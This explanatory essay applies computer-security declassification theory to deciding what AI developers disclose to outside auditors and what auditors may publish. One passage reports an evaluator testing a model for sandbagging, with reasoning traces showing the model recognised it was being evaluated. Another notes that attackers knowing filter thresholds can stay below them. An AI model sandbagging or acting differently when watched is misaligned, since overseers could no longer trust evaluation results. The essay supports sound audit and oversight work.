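# Declassification policies as a way to specify what AI developers release to outside auditors

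## What is a declassification policy, and what secrets does an AI audit involve?

In computer security, declassification is the deliberate release of information that a system otherwise keeps secret. A declassification policy specifies precisely what may be released, who may release it, and where in the system and when the release may happen. Researchers developed the idea for programs that handle confidential data, such as payroll databases, online shops and login screens. To be useful, these programs must release some information that depends on that data.

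The companies that build the most capable AI systems have a similar problem when they admit auditors, outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims. An auditor has to see things that the developer hides from competitors and the public, and then report something. Developers and auditors mostly negotiate in private how much the auditor sees and how much it reports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

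### Security levels and noninterference

The formal theory gives each piece of data a security level, a label that specifies who may see it. The simplest scheme has two levels, low for public data and high for private data. Larger schemes put several levels in order, and information may flow from less secret levels to more secret ones, but never the reverse. The observer, whom the literature often calls the attacker, is anyone who sees the low data and might work out something about the high data from it. The theory concerns what observers could learn, whether or not they are hostile.

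Ordinary access control restricts who may open a file, but not what a program does with the contents afterward, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax program that runs on a home computer and sends billing details to its vendor. The program needs the user's financial records to do its job, and the user cannot easily tell whether the billing message also contains some of them.

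Leaks of this sort can be hard to spot even in very short programs. Suppose that `secret` is a high variable and `leak` a low one:

```
if (secret % 2 == 0) leak = 0;
else leak = 1;
```

If `secret` is 6, `leak` ends up as 0, and if `secret` is 7, `leak` ends up as 1. Anyone who can read `leak` therefore learns whether the secret is even or odd, although neither line copies it. Smith calls this an implicit flow, unlike the explicit flow of a plain copy such as `leak = secret`.

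Noninterference is the strict baseline that forbids both. Under it, nothing an observer can see depends on the secrets. To apply the test, imagine running a program twice with the same public data and different secrets. If the public results can ever differ, the program fails. In symbols, write μ ≈ ν when two states of the computer's memory, μ and ν, agree on every low variable. Let μ′ and ν′ be the states after the program has run. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair,

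μ ≈ ν implies μ′ ≈ ν′,

provided that both runs finish.

Because of that proviso, a program that loops forever whenever the secret is not zero passes the test, even though someone watching the screen could tell the two cases apart. Running time can also reveal secrets. Smith describes a program that took twice as long on one server when the secret was zero, only because of how the machine stored recently used data. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects secrets only relative to some model of what observers can see. In an AI audit, then, nobody can say what a developer has revealed without first listing everything the auditor can observe.

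### Why useful systems break the rule

A password checker cannot satisfy noninterference, because its visible result has to depend on the secret password. For example, a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and someone whose first guess is rejected learns that 9,999 remain. This leak is tiny, but any working PIN checker will have it.

The average of a list of secret salaries is a similar case, because it depends on every salary. If one of ten employees earns 10,000 more, the average rises by 1,000. Smith makes the same point about census totals, which the public needs but a statistical office can calculate only from private returns. Noninterference forbids all such releases, and Smith lists this strictness among the obstacles that had kept the analysis from wide practical use.

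Declassification permits chosen exceptions to noninterference. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, hold that any definition of security with declassification should weaken noninterference, so that the strict rule still applies to whatever the policy does not release. They worry mainly that an observer might use a permitted release to extract more than anyone intended. In their example, a shop may record up to four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase. This rule limits how many digits are released but not who picks them, so an attacker who can ask for different digits each time needs only four purchases to collect a sixteen-digit number. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore sort policies by *what* information is released, *who* releases it, *where* in the system and *when*.

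### What an AI developer keeps secret

Brundage and colleagues list about thirty kinds of non-public material that an auditor might ask for, from the model to casual conversations with employees. Both the reasons for secrecy and the auditor's reasons for wanting access differ from item to item.

Developers guard a model's internals most closely: its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) and its unreleased checkpoints (versions saved during training). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Activations are less obviously dangerous, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that they can help an outsider reverse-engineer parts of the model. Auditors want internals because a model may have abilities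 or tendencies that do not show in its answers. They also ask for "helpful-only" versions, which answer harmful requests that the public version would refuse. These versions let an auditor measure what the model can do, but a malicious auditor could use one to prepare a cyberattack.

Raw reasoning traces are the text that many models generate step by step before a final answer. Developers usually show customers only a summary. A competitor can train a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, a technique known as distillation, and traces are especially useful for this. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, identifies traces as a prime target and adds that the copy may lack the original's safety measures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of extracting more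 than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Auditors read traces to check whether a good test result is misleading. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Apollo put the model in a setting where high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, so the answers alone gave no reason to doubt the result. But its traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was being evaluated in 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs.

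Training data show which dangerous subjects a model may have learned about, but they also show how a company selects and cleans its data, a trade secret that competitors could copy. An auditor needs the full reports and transcripts from internal tests to check a developer's published claims, for instance to see whether the developer tested the model only with its safeguards switched on. Charnock and colleagues note that those transcripts can contain hazardous details about pathogens or about ways around the safeguards.

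Monitoring records include system logs, incident reports and the settings of the filters that look for misuse. An auditor can use them to judge whether the safeguards work outside the laboratory. But an attacker who knows a filter's exact threshold can try to stay below it, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that detailed documentation of safeguards could enable exploitation. Logs may also contain what users typed, so releasing them can harm people who have no part in the audit. Internal documents, such as board minutes, approval emails and records of computing use, reveal business plans as well as safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see them because testing a model reveals little about how a company handles its risks, especially when the company uses the model internally and never sells it.

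### The first release and the second

Information leaves a developer's control in two steps. The developer gives it to the auditor (the first release), and the auditor then passes it to the public or another body, usually as a report (the second release).

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes separate controls for each release. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements before they receive confidential material, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also separated the two steps. METR, a non-profit evaluator, received access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as raw reasoning traces and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies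 approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. The first release can also happen on the developer's premises, as in the six days of work at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The two steps carry different risks. In the first, the information goes to a few named people under contract. It could still leak, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The second release is public and cannot be undone. It can also have more than one audience. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a summary or redacted version, and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

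Evaluators, like developers, have reasons to withhold some information. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency as an evaluator's default. According to a summary by its British counterpart, AISI, the piece still allows evaluators to withhold weapons-related or cyber datasets and methods for defeating safeguards, since publishing them could assist misuse or spoil future tests.

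One could label information "developer", "auditor" or "public", from most to least secret. Releases from developer to auditor and from auditor to public would each move information down a level, which noninterference forbids. Even a one-word verdict that a model passed would violate noninterference if it depended on secret test results, just as rejecting a PIN does. The two releases also need separate rules, because the public learns little or nothing from an audit if the auditor sees little or may publish nothing.

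### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for the first release. They start from a common distinction between three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each word or word fragment it produced. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model's activations and to its gradients, which show how to adjust the weights in training, and lets the auditor retrain the model towards a chosen goal. The developer can provide this without handing over the weights, because the auditor can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers.

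The three access levels combine these depths with information about the model and with time for the work:

| Access level | What the auditor can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model before launch, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read raw reasoning traces; switch safety filters on and off | The model's standing instructions; topics excluded from training data; brief statements about internal tests; the safeguards in place and how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
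| AL2 (grey-box) | Everything in AL1; train the model further on the auditor's own data; change how it selects words; see word probabilities and filter responses | Everything in AL1; tool and run-time settings; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Everything in AL2; view and change activations; retrain the model towards a chosen goal; examine the filters directly | Everything in AL2; a breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

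Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it in detail. In January 2026, they thought developers could clearly provide AL2, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. In some respects, the access evaluators received fell short even of AL1. For example, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Calling AL1 "black-box" can also be misleading, because it includes raw reasoning traces and helpful-only models, two of the items developers have most reason to protect.

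An access level is a package of permissions for one recipient, whereas a security level is a label on a piece of information. The access level roughly determines what an auditor receives in the first release. It does not determine who at the company must authorise each item, whether the auditor may combine several permitted answers to work out something they were not permitted to receive, or what may later appear in a public report. Computer scientists devised declassification policies to answer similar questions about software. There appears to be no published proposal to use them for AI audits, so any such use, including the three labels suggested above, is new and untested. Could a declassification policy express the rules for both releases, and who would write it?

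## How can a policy state exactly what may be released?

Noninterference requires that changing the secrets never changes what an observer sees. A policy on *what* may be released applies this test only to changes that leave everything the policy releases the same. A precise way to describe partial knowledge makes such a policy easier to write.

### What an observer knows

Suppose that the secret is a whole number. Someone who knows only whether it is even or odd can tell 6 from 7, but not 6 from 8. Sabelfeld and Sands describe such knowledge with an equivalence relation, which sorts the possible secrets into classes. The observer cannot tell apart two secrets in the same class. For parity there are two classes, the even numbers and the odd numbers:

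m Parity n if and only if m mod 2 = n mod 2,

where "m mod 2" is the remainder after dividing m by 2. A relation called All puts every number in one class, so the observer knows nothing. The identity relation, Id, gives each number a class of its own, so the observer knows the secret exactly.

Now let s(m) be what the observer sees when the secret is m and the public data stay fixed. The system releases no more than the parity if, for all m and n,

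m Parity n implies s(m) = s(n).

The formula means that any two secrets with the same parity must produce identical output. A system that prints only whether the secret is even or odd passes, but one that prints its last digit fails, because 6 and 8 have the same parity and would produce different output. A system that prints nothing also passes, because the policy limits what may be released but does not require any release. Replacing Parity with All in the formula gives noninterference, where all secrets must produce identical output.

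The choice of relation matters even when the releases are equally small. Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic (2011), in *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security*, consider a program that prints 1 if a secret number is zero and 2 otherwise. The program is secure under a policy that releases whether the number is zero, but insecure under one that releases only whether it is negative, because 0 and 1 are both non-negative and produce different outputs.

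A policy that covers several secrets can assign each one a function whose output may be released. Ngo, Naumann and Rezk (2020) write policies this way in *Type-based Declassification for Free*. For example, assigning the function `x mod 2` to a secret `x` permits the release of whether `x` is odd or even. Any secret without a function stays secret.

Requiring identical output is too strict for systems that behave randomly. Suppose that a program adds a secret coin flip, 0 or 1, to a secret number and prints the parity of the sum. Two runs with the same secret number can print different results, yet an observer learns nothing about the number from either one. *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by asking whether the output and the secret are independent once the released value is fixed. If two secrets share a released value, any output that is possible with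 one must be possible with the other. For example, if the policy releases the last two binary digits of a number, a program may print the last one, because anyone who knows both digits already knows it. The test checks only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. The parity program would therefore still pass if its coin landed heads 99% of the time, although an observer could then guess whether the number is odd or even and be right 99% of the time.

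### Delimited release

In 2004, Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, gave a definition for whole programs. The programmer marks certain expressions as escape hatches, whose values the program may release. Let e₁, …, eₙ be the escape hatches. As before, μ ≈ ν means that two starting states of the memory agree on all public data, and μ′ and ν′ are the states after the program has run. The program satisfies delimited release if, for every μ and ν,

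μ ≈ ν and e₁(μ) = e₁(ν), …, eₙ(μ) = eₙ(ν) together imply μ′ ≈ ν′,

again provided that both runs finish. In words, if two starting states agree on the public data and on the value of every escape hatch, an observer must not be able to tell the runs apart. Without escape hatches, the definition is the same as noninterference. When there are more than two security levels, the test is repeated for an observer at each level, counting only the escape hatches open to that observer.

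A payroll program that releases the average salary passes the test, with the average as its escape hatch. If two employees swap salaries, the average and the output stay the same. Sabelfeld and Myers then describe an attack in which the program first overwrites every salary with one employee's salary, so the "average" it releases is that employee's pay. The line of code that makes the release has not changed, but the program now fails the test. Suppose two employees earn 2 and 3 in one starting state, and 3 and 2 in the other. The original average is 2.5 in both, but the altered program releases 2 in the first case and 3 in the second.

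The definition catches this because it calculates each escape hatch from the initial data. An audit agreement would need a similar precaution. If it let an auditor publish "the average score", someone could later narrow the set of tests to one, and the same wording would then let the auditor publish a single result.

### Conditional release

An escape hatch can combine public and secret data, which allows some releases to depend on a condition. Sabelfeld and Sands give this example:

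```
if (payment > threshold) then topsecret else secret
```

The payment is public. Someone who pays more than the threshold may learn `topsecret`, and anyone else may learn only the less sensitive `secret`. A public value can also determine how much a multiplication reveals. If `h` is secret and `l` is public, releasing `h * l` reveals `h` whenever `l` is not zero, because the observer can divide by `l`. When `l` is zero, the product is always zero and reveals nothing about `h`.

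Van Delft and Bubel (2015), in *Dependency-Based Information Flow Analysis with Declassification in a Program Logic*, write the condition and the content separately, as a pair. One of their pairs is

(password = guess, (salary1 + salary2)/2),

which permits the release of the average of two salaries if the user has entered the right password. Two starting states agree on this pair unless the condition holds in both and the averages differ.

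If a condition for releasing information depends on secrets, revealing whether it was met can reveal something about them. Van Delft and Bubel's main example is a program that decrypts a message and returns it only if two validity checks succeed. A user who gets no message learns that at least one check failed. Their policy therefore has two entries. The first always permits the program to reveal whether both checks succeeded, but not which one failed. The second permits it to reveal the message if both checks succeeded.

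The same thing could happen in an audit. Suppose a developer agrees to hand over a test's transcripts only if the model scored above 50. An auditor who receives no transcripts then knows that the score was 50 or lower, so a complete policy would have to list that fact as a separate release.

### Why disguising a secret may not protect it

A function is invertible if each result comes from only one input. Releasing an invertible function of a secret releases the secret. Suppose a developer keeps a test score x confidential but publishes an "index" equal to 2x + 7. Anyone who knows the formula and sees an index of 87 can work out that the score was 40.

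In the relation model, this follows in one step. If f is invertible, then

f(e(μ)) = f(e(ν)) if and only if e(μ) = e(ν).

The escape hatches e and f(e) therefore divide the possible secrets into the same classes. Sabelfeld and Sands conclude that a program can declare f(h) as its escape hatch, print h itself, and still satisfy delimited release.

Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, trace this view to a little-known 1953 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon treated all faithful encodings of a fact as the same information. For example, a program that prints 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones reveals as much as one that prints "Even" and "Odd". More generally, one release reveals no more than another exactly when its result is a function of the other's.

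Whether a function is invertible depends on which secrets are possible. Squaring a whole number hides whether it was negative, so the square reveals less than the number. But if test scores are never negative, squaring them hides nothing.

A hash function scrambles a password so that recovering it should take impractically long, and system designers often treat the result as safe to release. Delimited release, however, ignores how long a calculation takes. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a program that releases a password's hash and then prints the password itself if no other password has the same hash. The program satisfies delimited release even though it leaks the password, so the definition is too permissive for long, random passwords. But hashing a score between 0 and 100 gives little protection in practice, because anyone who knows the hash function can hash all 101 possible scores and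 look for a match.

### How permitted releases combine

Someone who receives two releases can tell two secrets apart if either release separates them. The combined relation therefore contains only the pairs that both releases leave indistinguishable. If ⟨e⟩ is the relation for an escape hatch e, then

⟨e₁, e₂⟩ = ⟨e₁⟩ ∩ ⟨e₂⟩,

where ∩ means "the pairs in both". In an example from Hunt and colleagues, the secret is one of four colours: red, orange, green or blue. One release tells whether it is a primary colour, which here means red or blue. The other tells whether it is a traffic-light colour, which means anything except blue. If the secret is red, the first answer leaves two possibilities and the second leaves three, but only red fits both.

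Averages can combine in the same way. Suppose that a model has taken four secret tests, A to D, each with a whole-number score from 0 to 100. The developer allows an auditor to publish two averages:

- Tests A, B and C average 60, so their scores add up to 180.
- Tests A, B, C and D average 55, so their scores add up to 220.

Subtracting one total from the other shows that D scored 40. Neither average is enough to work this out alone, because the first does not include D and the second is consistent with any score for D from 0 to 100. The separate scores for A, B and C remain unknown, because many sets of three scores add up to 180.

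A policy that lists both averages as escape hatches therefore permits the release of D's score, even if its author did not notice. A program that printed the score outright would satisfy delimited release. The formal test does not flag the addition of the second average, because permitting more releases never makes a secure program insecure, as Balliu and colleagues prove. Someone has to work out what the whole list reveals. That list should include earlier releases, because a reader who saw the first average in last year's report can still use it to calculate D's score.

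The same calculation explains the credit card attack. Any four digits divide the 10¹⁶ possible card numbers into 10,000 classes of a trillion numbers each, and each new set of four digits divides those classes further. But if the shop always records the last four, later purchases reveal nothing new, so the rule should specify which digits may be released or control who chooses them.

A list of escape hatches cannot express a policy that permits either of two releases but not both. Sabelfeld and Myers acknowledge this limit, which arises because their definition assumes that a program may release everything on the list. Yet people often want such policies. *Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs* (Ahmadian, Soloviev and Balliu, 2023) gives the example of a medical trial that may reveal any two of a participant's height, age and weight, but not all three, because the three together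 might identify the person. For the test scores, the corresponding policy would permit the release of either average but not both.

Ordinary security levels cannot express a policy that allows the release of either of two items but not both, because an observer who may see each item may also see them together. *Renaming or Tightness* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) uses an extended theory with separate operations for "one or the other" and "both". In its example, a consultancy holds the files of two competing clients, and no report may draw on both. A report may safely include the same summary twice if the summary draws on only one file. But Xu and colleagues prove that a broad class of automatic checkers must reject that report, because the checkers do not retain the information that the two copies share a source. They also describe a method that avoids this error.

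### Limits on the amount of information

A policy can also limit how much an observer learns without specifying which facts. The simplest measure is the number of classes that a release can distinguish. Parity distinguishes two, and four digits of a card number distinguish 10,000. The base-2 logarithm of this number gives the amount in bits, which is one for parity and about 13.3 for the four digits.

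Small amounts add up quickly. Suppose that a model has a secret whole-number score from 0 to 100, and an auditor may ask whether it is at least some chosen number. Each answer is a single yes or no. If the score is 84, the questions might go as follows:

| Question | Answer | Scores still possible | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50? | Yes | 50 to 100 | 51 |
| At least 75? | Yes | 75 to 100 | 26 |
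| At least 88? | No | 75 to 87 | 13 |
| At least 81? | Yes | 81 to 87 | 7 |
| At least 84? | Yes | 84 to 87 | 4 |
| At least 86? | No | 84 or 85 | 2 |
| At least 85? | No | 84 | 1 |

Seven yes/no questions are enough to find any score, because their answers can distinguish up to 2⁷ = 128 cases. Six are not always enough, since 2⁶ is only 64. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the same attack on an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. An attacker can find the exact balance by varying the price.

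The form of the questions greatly affects how much the answers reveal. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* compares threshold questions with a password checker, which answers only whether a guess is exactly right. An attacker can distinguish up to 2ᵏ classes of secret values with k threshold questions, but only k + 1 with k guesses. Seven wrong guesses at the score would still leave 94 possibilities. Threshold questions also reveal less if the auditor must choose them all before hearing any answers, because seven fixed thresholds divide the scores into only eight bands.

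*Anosy* (Guria, Vazou and colleagues, 2022) presents software that tracks what an observer could have worked out about a secret. In the paper's example, the secret is a user's location on a grid, and an app may ask whether the user is within 100 units of a given point, counting distance along the grid lines. A "yes" for the point (200, 200) leaves 20,201 possible locations. A second "yes" for (400, 200) leaves only (300, 200). Under a policy that at least 100 locations must remain possible, Anosy would stop the program at the second question. In tests, its more precise version answered up to 14 questions before reaching the limit. A refusal could also reveal the location if a system refused the second question only when the true answer was "yes".

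Counting classes ignores the fact that some secrets are likelier than others. The two usual measures that include probabilities both compare an observer's uncertainty before and after the release. Let S be the secret, O the output, and p(s) the probability that the secret is s. Shannon entropy measures average uncertainty:

H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s)).

The Σ means that one adds up the terms for all possible secrets. Shannon leakage is the amount by which the output reduces this uncertainty:

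H(S) − H(S|O),

where H(S|O) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the output.

Min-entropy leakage concerns the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Before the release, the best guess is the likeliest secret, so the chance of success is V(S) = max p(s). Afterwards, the average chance is

V(S|O) = Σ p(o) max p(s|o),

where the sum runs over the possible outputs o and the maximum is over the secrets. The leakage is

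log₂(V(S|O) / V(S)).

One bit of min-entropy leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess. If all secrets are equally likely and the program is deterministic, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of classes. For a score from 0 to 100, one threshold question raises the chance from 1 in 101 to 2 in 101.

Smith uses two programs to argue that Shannon leakage can badly understate a danger. The figures below are for those programs run on a random 64-bit secret.

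| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1 | About 8.2 bits | About 61 bits | About 1 in 8 |
| Always prints the last 9 binary digits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) |

The second program is slightly worse by Shannon's measure, even though the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight. The first is worse by min-entropy.

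But by min-entropy, asking whether the score is at least 50 leaks one bit, the same as asking whether it is exactly 73, even though repeated threshold questions find the score much faster than repeated guesses. Shannon leakage distinguishes them, at about 1 bit for the threshold and 0.08 bits for the guess. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over which measure to use. Smith favours min-entropy as a foundation but doubts that any single number can capture a range of complex threats. For example, a program that always reveals all but the last three binary digits leaks almost exactly as much min-entropy as the first program in the table. It is more dangerous than the first if an attacker may guess several times, but it may be safer if a wrong guess sets off an alarm.

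No measure of quantity reflects what the information is about. Hunt and colleagues quote Shannon's remark that two sources can produce information at the same rate without producing the same information. Suppose a developer treats any score of 50 or more on a weapons test as a sign of danger. An auditor could ask whether the score is at least 50, or whether it is even. Both questions split the 101 possible scores into groups of 51 and 50, so if all scores are equally likely, every measure above gives them the same leakage. The first answer reveals to the public whether the model crossed the danger line, while the second reveals almost nothing useful. A limit of one bit would allow either question, whereas a list of escape hatches can permit one and forbid the other. A numerical limit is more useful as a second check on such a list, because it can stop a series of individually harmless questions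 that together identify the secret.

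## How can a policy say who may release a secret, where and when?

A list of escape hatches permits the release of certain values, but it does not restrict who releases them, how or when. If a developer's list included the model's average test score, an intern could email that score to a journalist before the launch without breaking the policy. Computer scientists have devised separate rules for who may release information, where in a system and when.

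### Labels with owners

Early systems for controlling information flow left declassification to code that everyone had to trust. That arrangement fails when the parties distrust one another and recognise no common authority. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, proposed labels that record who owns each piece of data. In this decentralised label model, a label has an entry for each owner, followed by the readers whom that owner accepts. For example, the label

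{Ana: Ana, Developer; Developer: Developer}

has two owners. Ana accepts herself and the developer as readers, while the developer accepts only itself. Since a reader needs the consent of every owner, only the developer may read the data.

Owners may relax their own entries by adding readers or removing the entries, but they may not change anyone else's. When a program combines data from several sources, the result carries all of their entries, because it may reveal something about each source.

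An invented example shows how the model would work in an AI audit. Ana uses a developer's chatbot, and a filter scores her conversation for possible misuse. An auditor wants to read the developer's log, which records how far that score was from the filter's secret threshold.

| Data | Label | Who may read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's conversation | {Ana: Ana, Developer} | Ana and the developer |
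| The filter's threshold | {Developer: Developer} | The developer |
| The log entry, which depends on both | {Ana: Ana, Developer; Developer: Developer} | The developer |
| The log entry after the developer agrees to the audit | {Ana: Ana, Developer; Developer: Developer, Auditor} | The developer |
| The log entry after Ana agrees too | {Ana: Ana, Developer, Auditor; Developer: Developer, Auditor} | The developer and the auditor |

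The developer's consent has no effect until Ana also consents. She cannot read the log entry about her own conversation because it might reveal the threshold.

Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, state the rule for such changes precisely. Let A be a label that contains, for each owner who has authorised the change, an entry with no readers at all. A program may replace the label L₁ with L₂ if

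L₁ ⊑ L₂ ∪ A.

The symbol ⊑ means that every entry on the left has a counterpart on the right that is at least as strict and comes from the same owner or someone entitled to act for that owner. If the developer has authorised the change, A contains an entry for the developer that admits nobody. No entry could be stricter, so the developer's entry in L₂ can be as loose as the developer likes. A has no such entry for Ana, so L₂ must keep her restrictions.

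A real log might hold conversations from a million users, and a summary of it would need a million consents. The model can avoid this by letting one party act for others. In the 1997 paper's example of a medical study, patients authorise a small program to act for them. It removes their names and replaces their restrictions with one that the researchers control. After that, the patients have no further say, and the researchers may publish whatever they derive from the records. An AI developer's users could authorise a similar program, but they would have to trust it completely. Myers and Liskov recommend giving an owner's authority only to the small part of a program that makes the final release, so that mistakes elsewhere in the program cannot expose the data.

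### Attackers who influence a release

Ownership settles who may order a release, but someone else may still be able to influence what comes out. Consider this line, adapted from Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*:

```
if (approved) report = declassify(score);
```

The owner of `score` has authorised the release, but an attacker who can change `approved` controls whether it happens. An attacker who can copy another secret into `score` can have that secret released instead, under the owner's authority.

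Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification to rule out both attacks. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a system can learn no more than one who merely watches. To apply the test, one first marks the data and code that the attacker can change as untrusted, and everything else as trusted. Let P[a] be the program when the attacker carries out the attack a, which may consist of doing nothing. The program is robust if, for any two starting states μ and ν and any two attacks a and a′,

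P[a] looks the same from μ and ν implies P[a′] looks the same from μ and ν,

leaving aside runs that never finish. If one attack cannot tell two secrets apart, no other attack may do so either.

Suppose the score is 40 in both starting states, but the filter's threshold is 70 in one and 80 in the other. An attacker who only watches sees 40 both times. If the attacker can copy the threshold into `score` before the release, the program prints 70 in one and 80 in the other, so it is not robust. It becomes robust if only trusted code can change `score` and `approved`.

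Robust declassification does not limit what the program releases. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that it treats every leak as intended unless an attacker can affect the leak. A program that always published all of a developer's secret test results would pass, because an attacker would learn nothing more by interfering. Robust declassification therefore needs to be combined with a policy on what may be released, such as delimited release.

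### Endorsement and its dangers

Strict robustness would make most audits impossible, because auditors influence what they learn by choosing which questions to put to a model and which documents to request. Myers and colleagues describe a similar problem for a shop that has two secrets for sale and lets the buyer choose one. The buyer's choice determines which secret is released, so the shop's program is not robust, even though the shop is willing to sell either one.

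Their solution is endorsement, which marks information as trustworthy enough to influence a decision about release. The shop endorses the buyer's choice. Myers and colleagues then weaken the test to "qualified robustness", which treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything. The buyer's choice no longer counts as an attack, but other interference still does. In particular, the buyer must not control whether an endorsement happens. A developer could use this rule to let an auditor pick one of two test scores without letting the auditor change what the developer has stored under each test's name.

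Endorsement creates a new opening for attackers. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates this with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer whom both trust. Each bid carries a label so strict that neither bidder can read it without the other's consent. Alice bids 100. Bob cannot see this, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus 1" as his own bid. The label rules permit it because the result is as secret as the bid it came from. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins with 101 without having learned Alice's bid in advance.

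The auctioneer mistakenly accepted, as Bob's own choice, a number that depended on something Bob could not read. Cecchetti and colleagues forbid this with a condition called transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could already read everything that went into it. Bob's bid must then carry a label that lets Bob read it, and the ordinary flow rules stop him from copying Alice's bid into it. The stricter secrecy label had made the auction less secure because it allowed this copying.

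The same trick could corrupt an audit. Suppose a developer must submit a pass mark before it learns its model's score on an auditor's secret test. If the developer could submit "the score minus 1", the model would always pass. Transparent endorsement would forbid the auditor's system from accepting that pass mark but allow it to accept any number the developer chose itself.

Nonmalleable information flow covers both declassification and endorsement, whereas the first definitions of robust declassification did not allow endorsement. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading either. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) allows some endorsement but does not prevent malleable flows in general.

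Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, put all these guarantees in a common form. They compare the real attacker with an imaginary weaker one. A program has a given property if, for every real attack, some attack by the weaker attacker would have produced the same trusted outputs and the same leaks. The properties differ only in what the weaker attacker may do:

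| Property | May the weaker attacker read public data? | May the weaker attacker change untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | Yes | No |
| Transparent endorsement | No | Yes, but only to values it supplies itself |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes | Yes, but only to values it supplies itself |

Under nonmalleable information flow, auditors could choose their questions but would gain nothing by submitting one computed from data they could not read.

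These definitions depend only on a program's behaviour, whereas the 2017 version depends on where endorsements appear in the code. The older definition therefore rejects a program in which the auctioneer ignores the bids and always announces 0, even though Bob gains nothing from his trick there.

Kanniwadi and Myers also gave a computer-checked proof of a belief that programmers had long relied on. If a program passes their label checker, every attack on it is equivalent to one by an attacker who can only supply values to endorsements and read the results of declassifications. A security reviewer therefore needs to examine only those points in the program. The theorem covers a small model language and excludes leaks through programs that never finish. The conclusion can't safely be extended to a whole company, where information also moves through meetings and emails that no label checker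 examines.

### A fixed route through a declassifier

A policy about where a release happens can name the route that secrets must take. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this, because its permitted flows are transitive: if information may pass from A to B and from B to C, it may also pass from A to C directly. Intransitive noninterference drops that assumption. The standard policy has three levels, with arrows for the permitted flows:

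secret → declassifier → public

Public information may also flow up to the secret level, but no arrow leads straight from secret to public. Everything that comes out must pass through the declassifier. An audit with two releases would need a longer chain:

developer's secrets → developer's reviewer → auditor → publication reviewer → public

The usual test deletes events from a system's history and checks whether an observer's view changes. Suppose a developer stores the score for test A on Monday, a reviewer approves a release on Tuesday, the developer stores the score for test B on Wednesday, and the auditor looks at the system on Thursday. Under ordinary noninterference between developer and auditor, deleting both of the developer's actions must leave the auditor's view unchanged. Under intransitive noninterference, Monday's action may affect the auditor because the reviewer acted after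 it, but Wednesday's action must not. If deleting Wednesday's action would change the auditor's view on Thursday, some information has bypassed the reviewer.

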